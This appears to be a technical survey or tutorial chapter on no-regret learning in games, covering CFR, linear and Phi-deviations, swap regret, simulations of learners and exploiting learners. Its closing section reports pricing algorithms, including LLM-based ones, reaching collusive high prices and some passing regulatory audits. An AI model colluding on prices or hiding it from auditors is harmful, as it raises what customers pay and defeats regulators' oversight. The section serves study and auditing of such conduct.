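In an extensive-form game, a full strategy specifies an action at every decision point, so the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Even external regret seems impractical to track separately for each strategy. Martin Zinkevich and others introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007, and later poker programs relied on it. CFR instead runs a small learner at each decision point, which rates actions by what they would earn if the player had played to reach that point.

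In *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2021), including Greenwald and the poker researcher Michael Bowling, extended CFR to stronger deviations. They use "hindsight rationality" to mean having no regret with respect to a chosen set of deviations. They imagine a player who moves through the game tree with a recommended strategy. At each decision point, the player can follow the recommendation without looking at it, override it without looking, or look and then decide. How complicated the deviation is depends on what the player remembers of earlier recommendations. With full memory, the number of possible memories grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

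Earlier types of deviation kept this manageable in different ways. A causal deviation replaces the strategy for the rest of the game once a trigger occurs. An action deviation changes a single decision. A counterfactual deviation steers play towards one decision point, changes the action there, and then follows the recommendations again. Morrill and colleagues combined these into partial sequence deviations, which follow the recommendations for a while, override them for a while, and then follow them again.

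Allowing deviations to return to the recommendations makes the set smaller. A deviation that overrides everything after its trigger must specify an action at every later decision point on every branch, whereas one that returns specifies only a single path. For a player with 20 decision points, three actions at each and a depth of four, the leading terms in their count give about 70 billion causal deviations that don't depend on the recommendations. There are 240 partial sequence deviations of the matching type and 2,160 of the strongest type.

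Extensive-form regret minimisation is an algorithm that applies regret matching at each decision point. It weights each regret by the probability that the deviation would have reached that point with a particular memory, then plays a fixed point of the averaged action changes. In benchmark games, stronger deviation types usually led to better results.

The original paper stated without qualification that a player with no regret for partial sequence deviations cannot gain from causal ones. Revan MacQueen found a counterexample in 2022. The corrected version adds a condition called observable sequential rationality, which requires the player to have no regret from any decision point onwards, even at points that only a deviation would reach. The algorithm meets this condition, so its guarantee still holds, but the equilibrium concept without the condition is weaker than the paper first stated.

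### Linear deviations and beyond

Linear deviations are stronger than the trigger deviations that define extensive-form correlated equilibrium. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, illustrate the difference with a signalling game. A student privately knows whether their type is good or bad and sends one of two signals to a professor. A referee recommends a signal for each type, independently and at random, and the professor accepts the student if they send the signal recommended for the good type. A bad student who knows only their own recommendation is accepted half the time whatever they send, so no trigger deviation helps. A linear deviation in effect lets the bad student learn the signal recommended for the good type. Sending that signal guarantees acceptance and raises the student's average reward from 3.5 to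 5.

Efficient algorithms for linear deviations now exist for game trees and for general convex sets. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader class of deviations, which compute a fixed list of features of the chosen point and then apply a matrix to that list. If the features are all products of up to ℓ coordinates, the deviations are polynomials of degree ℓ. The number of free coefficients, k, measures the size of the set of deviations. In 20 dimensions, linear deviations with a constant term have 420 coefficients, and quadratic ones have 4,620.

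A player can bring average regret below ε in a number of rounds equal to a polynomial in k divided by ε². Zhang and colleagues also prove that some dependence on k is unavoidable. For every k, some set of deviations and some opponent force regret of at least ε until the number of rounds reaches the smaller of √k/4 and a number exponential in a power of 1/ε.

The 2008 reduction does not achieve this directly, because finding a fixed point of a general non-linear function is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. An expected fixed point can be used instead. This is a probability distribution over points x for which φ(x) − x averages to zero. Since rewards are linear in x, applying φ then leaves the player's expected reward unchanged, so the second line of the proof still holds in expectation. *Beyond Normal Form*, a chapter of the 2026 tutorial by Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, gives a simple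 way to approximate an expected fixed point. The method starts at any point x₁, applies φ repeatedly to get x₂, …, x_K, and chooses one of these K points uniformly at random. The average of φ(x) − x is then (x_{K+1} − x₁)/K, because the intermediate terms cancel, and this shrinks as K grows.

The method works even when φ has no fixed point. Suppose φ maps every number in the interval from 0 to 1 that is below 1/2 to 1, and the rest to 0. Then φ maps no number to itself, but choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability is an exact expected fixed point.

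The same iteration helps with the search over Φ. It can be hard to tell whether a given matrix defines a valid deviation φ, one that maps every allowed choice to an allowed choice, but the learner can run the iteration without knowing. Either the iteration stays inside the set of allowed choices and produces an expected fixed point, or it reaches a point that φ sends outside the set, which proves φ invalid and lets the learner narrow its search.

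*Phi-Regret and Multicalibration* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) describes a newer method, by Gabriele Farina and Juan Perdomo, that doesn't need fixed points. The player forecasts the next reward function and plays a best response to the forecast, much as in Foster and Vohra's work. The forecast errors must average out under one test for each deviation. For linear deviations, the method gives a better dependence on the dimension and avoids the question of which matrices are valid. It isn't known whether the method leads to fast algorithms for computing an equilibrium without simulating repeated play.

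### Swap regret and the current limits

In 2023, two groups showed how to reduce full swap regret even when a player has exponentially many actions. With N actions and T rounds, average regret falls in proportion to log log(NT)/log T. It grows very slowly with N, but halving it requires roughly squaring the number of rounds. Lower bounds from 2024 show that, with so many actions, no algorithm can do fundamentally better against an arbitrary opponent.

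Regret can fall much faster when every player uses the prescribed algorithm, because each player's opponents then change their play gradually. The following bounds come from Pollatos and Marchesi's comparison and leave out factors that depend on the size of the game.

| Deviations | Player's choices | Opponents | Total regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | N actions, listed one by one | Same algorithm | Bounded for all T |
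| All | N plans, possibly exponentially many | Any | T · log log(NT)/log T |
| Trigger | Game tree | Same algorithm | log T |
| Linear | Game tree | Any | √T |
| Linear | Game tree | Same algorithm | log T |
| Linear | Set with linear constraints | Same algorithm | T^(1/3), up to logarithms |

Pollatos and Marchesi proved the results in the last two rows in November 2026, and the logarithmic bound answers a question that earlier researchers had left open. The omitted factors can be large. For game trees, the factor in their bound is the square of the number of players times the fourth power of M, the largest number of complete move sequences available to any player. With two players and M = 100, this factor is 400 million, so even if the remaining constant were 1, the bound on average regret would stay above 1 for about ten billion rounds.

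Equilibria can also be computed without learning. Zhang and colleagues gave an algorithm that computes an approximate Φ-equilibrium for their k-dimensional deviations in time polynomial in k and in the number of digits of accuracy. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, October 2026) shows that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist for full correlated equilibrium. It proves that in games where players choose from polytopes, computing a correlated equilibrium to high accuracy is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The result covers algorithms that output a list of polynomially many outcomes with their probabilities. If the error only has to shrink polynomially with the size of the game, the hardness result depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, for which OpenAI has announced a proof.

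A correlated equilibrium is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium because it takes only a linear program, but this advantage depends on being able to list every player's actions. In larger games, restricting Φ protects players against fewer deviations but gives them an equilibrium they can compute.

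## How no-regret learners behave in the long run

The convergence theorem describes the record of play as the number of rounds grows without limit. Jafari and colleagues simulated play over a finite number of rounds, using Hedge with a learning rate of 0.05 and the Hart–Mas-Colell rule for external regret. In every row of the table except the last, players learned after each round what each of their actions would have earned.

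| Game | Nash equilibrium | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Hedge | Play goes straight to mutual defection |
| Coordination game | (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R), worth 3, 2 and 1 to each player, plus mixed ones | Hedge | Usually (T, L), but (M, C) in one run |
| Matching pennies | Even mix | Hart–Mas-Colell | Frequencies cycle around 1/2, by 0.02 at round 1,000 and 0.0075 at round 10,000 |
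| Shapley game | Even mix | Hart–Mas-Colell | Ever longer cycles that do not shrink |
| Cost sharing, 12 actions | Demands of 4 and 6 | Both | Equilibrium after about 200 rounds (Hedge) or 400 (Hart–Mas-Colell) |
| Cost sharing, 6 actions, own payoff only | Demands of 4 and 6 | Hedge with 10 per cent random play | Equilibrium after about 2,000 rounds |

In the cost-sharing game, two players each demand an amount of a common resource and split the cost by a fixed formula. Players who saw only their own payoff took about ten times as long to reach equilibrium as informed Hedge players, even with half as many actions. Most of the delay came from one player, as the other found the equilibrium demand quickly.

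### When play settles

*On the Connection between No-Regret Learning, Fictitious Play, & Nash Equilibrium* (Greenwald, Ercal and colleagues, 2000) gives a short proof that if no-regret learners' mixed strategies themselves converge, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. Each player's average reward then converges to the reward at the limit, and the average reward of any fixed action converges to what that action earns against the others' limiting strategies. Because the players have no external regret, the fixed action can't earn more than the player's own limiting strategy, so no player gains by deviating. No-regret learners that don't reach a Nash equilibrium must therefore keep changing their strategies.

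No-regret learners have no reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so a player's average regret for not defecting equals the share of rounds they spent cooperating. As that regret vanishes, the learners stop cooperating, and both end up with 1 per round instead of 4.

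In the coordination game, the outcome depends on early random choices. A few can be enough to make the opponent play C more than one and a half times as often as L, at which point M beats T against the opponent's record. In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) explain why play then stays near the equilibrium it has approached. They study algorithms, including the Hart–Mas-Colell rule, that play only actions with positive regret whenever there are any. Once average play is close enough to an equilibrium in which each action is the only best reply, every other action has negative regret and the players stop using it.

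Matching pennies has no such resting point. The row player wins 1 if the two coins match, and the column player wins 1 if they don't. Marks proved that in a coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, each player's frequencies form an optimal strategy. In matching pennies, the only optimal strategy is to play heads and tails with equal probability. If the players have shown heads with frequencies p and q, their average external regrets add up to |p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2|, so both frequencies must be close to 1/2 when regret is low. The bound on regret after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T, so it falls by a factor of about 3.2 when T grows tenfold. The cycles in the simulation shrank by a factor of 2.7. The players' current strategies kept cycling, about 50 rounds out of step, as each player responded to the other.

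Jafari and colleagues also reported convergence to Nash equilibrium in games with two players and two actions each, even when the game isn't zero-sum. With two actions, "always play b" and "play b instead of a" change exactly the same rounds, so external and internal regret coincide. This guarantees a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and the scripted players of Chicken described earlier are a counterexample to the stronger claim. For the algorithms in their class, however, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that each player's frequencies approach Nash equilibria in three kinds of game:

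- games with the same best replies as a zero-sum game;
- weighted potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from switching, up to a scale factor for each player;
- games that eliminating strictly dominated actions reduces to one outcome.

Every two-by-two game without payoff ties belongs to at least one of these kinds. The 2001 finding therefore holds for the Hart–Mas-Colell rule and related rules, but not for no-regret learning in general.

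### The Shapley game

Lloyd Shapley devised this game as a counterexample to fictitious play, an older learning rule in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. At most one player gets a reward of 1 in any round, and all other rewards are 0. The table shows which player, if any, gets the 1.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Neither | Row player | Column player |
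| M | Column player | Neither | Row player |
| B | Row player | Column player | Neither |

At (T, C), the column player would rather play R. At (T, R), the row player would rather play M, and the cycle continues through (M, R), (M, L), (B, L) and (B, C) back to (T, C). Fictitious players respond to the whole history of play, so as that history grows, each new action must be played for longer before the other player switches. In the long run, each stage of the cycle lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each full cycle about ten times as long as the last.

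No-regret learners behave similarly to fictitious players but need much less information, since fictitious players must observe their opponents' actions and know their own payoff table. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out that if a player's largest regret is below ε, any action with positive regret earns within ε of the best reply to the opponent's record. As regret vanishes, players who choose only such actions come ever closer to fictitious play. In the Shapley game, their frequencies end up, with probability 1, either at the Nash equilibrium or on the cycle. The players do better on the cycle. One of them gets 1 at every stage, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the Nash equilibrium.

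The cycle has no external regret in the limit, but it is not a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a row player told to play T must not gain by switching to M, so (T, C) must be at least as likely as (T, R). A column player told to play R must not gain by switching to L, so (T, R) must be at least as likely as (M, R). The same reasoning continues through all six outcomes in the cycle and back to (T, C), so all six must be equally likely. The remaining incentive conditions mean that none of the three diagonal outcomes can be more likely than these six, so no outcome can have a probability above 1/6. In the lengthening cycle, the latest outcome repeatedly accounts for about 32 per cent of all rounds so far.

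The game thus distinguishes the two kinds of regret, and Greenwald and colleagues used it to compare them in 2004. They ran learners without internal regret for 10,000 rounds, using the quadratic and exponential rules in separate runs, with external-regret versions for comparison. For the internal-regret learners they tracked all nine outcomes, because the frequencies of single actions can't show whether the six outcomes of the cycle become equally frequent. The slides present the results only as graphs. By the bounds in the previous section, expected average internal regret at the end of these runs was at most about 0.014 with the quadratic rule and 0.02 with the exponential one.

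One external-regret learner did settle in 2001. It restarted Hedge after one round, then after two more, then three, and so on, with a learning rate of 1/√n in the nth block. Over 20,000 rounds its internal regrets approached zero, and Jafari and colleagues concluded that play was converging to the Nash equilibrium. But vanishing internal regret establishes only a correlated equilibrium. Each restart also returned both players to the even mix, which is this game's Nash equilibrium, so the restarts alone may have produced the result.

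### Opponents who react

Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. Always cooperating earns 4 per round, while always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Yet the player who always defects has no external regret, and the player who always cooperates has an average external regret of 1, because defecting against a cooperating opponent would have earned 5.

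The paradox arises because regret holds the opponent's moves fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, observe that this benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the player's actual actions while the player takes different ones. They add that a player can cheat by finding an action that always provokes the worst possible response and repeating it forever. The player has no regret, because every alternative would have done equally badly in those rounds.

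Policy regret is an alternative to external regret that compares the player's total with what the player would have earned by using one fixed action from the start, given how the opponent would have reacted. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting has a policy regret of about 3 per round and always cooperating has none. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that against some opponents, any play that keeps one kind of regret low makes the other grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Tit-for-tat is such an opponent, because low external regret requires defecting almost always, while low policy regret requires cooperating almost always.

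Low policy regret is also harder to guarantee. Suppose a player's first action is y with probability p. An opponent with unlimited memory can inflict the maximum loss in every later round if the first action was y, and no loss otherwise. The player can't undo the first action, whatever they learn later, so their expected policy regret over T rounds is about pT.

If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, a player can repeat each action for a block of rounds and treat the block's average reward as the reward of a single round. With blocks of ten against tit-for-tat, a cooperative block averages 3.6 after a defecting one, and a defecting block averages 1.4 after a cooperative one, so the learner learns that cooperation earns more. Learning in blocks is slower, and an algorithm whose external regret grows as √T ends up with policy regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000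 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies policy regret to games with changing, partly hidden states.

The conflict disappears when two players both use external-regret algorithms that respond slowly, such as Hedge. Arora and colleagues prove that each player then also has low policy regret, if the benchmark is what would have happened had the player switched to a fixed action a limited number of rounds earlier. Two Hedge players stuck in mutual defection have low policy regret by this measure, because a few rounds of cooperation would hardly change the other's play. The corresponding equilibrium concept, policy equilibrium, includes every coarse correlated equilibrium as well as other outcomes, so taking these reactions into account enlarges the set of possible outcomes.

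### What low regret permits

The guarantee doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, prove that for every Φ-equilibrium of a two-player game, some pair of no-Φ-regret algorithms converges to it. Their construction generalises the Chicken script described earlier. In the coordination game, two players could settle on either (T, L), worth 3 each, or (B, R), worth 1 each. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their algorithms and on random choices early in play.

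Even when average play converges to an equilibrium, individual rounds may not look like one. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which both players lose 6 when they tie. If the players take turns best-responding to each other, they cycle through the six outcomes that aren't ties. The average is a correlated equilibrium, but every round is predictable.

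A coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk start from a game in which two players earn 1 each if both choose A or both choose B, and 0 otherwise. They add an inferior copy of each action, A⁻ and B⁻, which always earns ε less than the original. Suppose a referee recommends (A⁻, A⁻) half the time and (B⁻, B⁻) the other half. With ε = 0.1, following the recommendations earns each player 0.9. Committing to A in advance earns only 0.5, because the other player plays B⁻ half the time. No other fixed action earns more than 0.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both players always use strictly dominated actions.

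Having no internal regret rules this out, because playing A instead of A⁻ gains 0.1 every time. Many no-external-regret algorithms avoid it too. In the class that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study, the share of rounds spent on strictly dominated actions goes to zero.

### Exploiting a learner

An opponent who knows how a learner works can exploit the learner. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing to one mixed strategy when the other player best-responds. Hartline presents a game in which a leader can earn much more than this against Hedge and similar algorithms, which favour the action with the highest total reward so far. In the entries below, a small parameter in the game is 0.1, and the leader's reward is listed first.

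| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose instead that the leader plays Up for 500 rounds and Down for the next 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always choose the action with the highest total so far; Hedge does nearly the same but switches more gradually. In the first half, the learner plays Left, whose total rises to 50. That total then falls by 1 per round in the second half, and Right, with a total of 0, overtakes it after 50 rounds. Mid is the best reply to Down, but its total is −500 after the first half and catches up only at the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the leader earns 2 in each, an average of 0.9 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

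No fixed action would have beaten the learner's total of 0, so its external regret is zero. But playing Mid instead of Right would have gained 1 in each of those 450 rounds, so its average internal regret is 0.45.

A learner with no swap regret limits any opponent to the Stackelberg value in the long run. For each action b the learner plays, low swap regret makes b nearly a best reply to the opponent's average play in the rounds where the learner uses it. The opponent therefore earns hardly more in those rounds than it would by committing to that average. Hartline notes that Bayesian and extensive-form games require stronger conditions.

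Protection from manipulation doesn't make swap-regret learning the best choice for both players. In Chicken, a driver who commits to driving on earns 7 per round against a learner without swap regret, who learns to give way. If both drivers are such learners, they approach a correlated equilibrium, where their rewards add up to at most 10.5. They can't both average 7, so at least one would do better by driving on in every round. (If both commit to this, they collide every time and get nothing.)

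Brown and colleagues show that in almost every two-player game without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, at least one of two no-swap-regret learners would gain by switching to a Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are an important exception, because their Stackelberg value equals the value of the game.

The leader needs to know the learner's rewards or learn enough about them by experiment. In one family of games, a leader can learn enough within a polynomial number of rounds against any learner with no swap regret, but needs exponentially many against one algorithm of the same general type as Hedge. A learner with no swap regret therefore prevents the leader from earning more than the Stackelberg value, but can make that value easier to reach.

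### Pricing algorithms and collusion

Two sellers who can each set a high or a low price may face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means both charge the high price, so customers pay more. Customers then benefit from learners that stop cooperating, but may not benefit from learners that take their rival's reactions into account.

Hartline reviews simulations in which pricing algorithms reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Many of the algorithms used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation from experience. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learners that remembered the previous round's prices learned a tit-for-tat pattern that kept prices high. Other researchers found high prices even without such memory, because the algorithms treated the payoff of each price as constant when it changed over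 time. Fish and colleagues reported collusive behaviour in 2024 from pricing algorithms based on large language models.

Inspecting the source code would reveal no intention to collude in such cases. Hartline and his co-authors therefore propose to audit sellers' data for swap regret. A seller passes if no rule for swapping each price it charged for another would have earned it much more, given what its rivals charged. Any seller can pass on its own by using known algorithms, and it can still use private information about demand. External regret would be a weaker test, because a rival could manipulate a seller who passes it into charging prices that are worse for customers.

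The number of rounds of data sufficient for the audit grows with (kp/(αr))², where k is the number of price levels, p the highest price, α the smallest probability with which the seller tries each price, and r the regret the regulator tolerates. With ten price levels up to 1, α = 0.01 and r = 0.05, this expression equals 400 million, which must still be multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

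Regulators also usually don't know a seller's costs, so the audit assumes whatever cost makes the seller's regret smallest. As a result, colluding sellers can pass. In a simulation, some Q-learners passed because their high prices looked like the competitive prices of sellers with higher costs.
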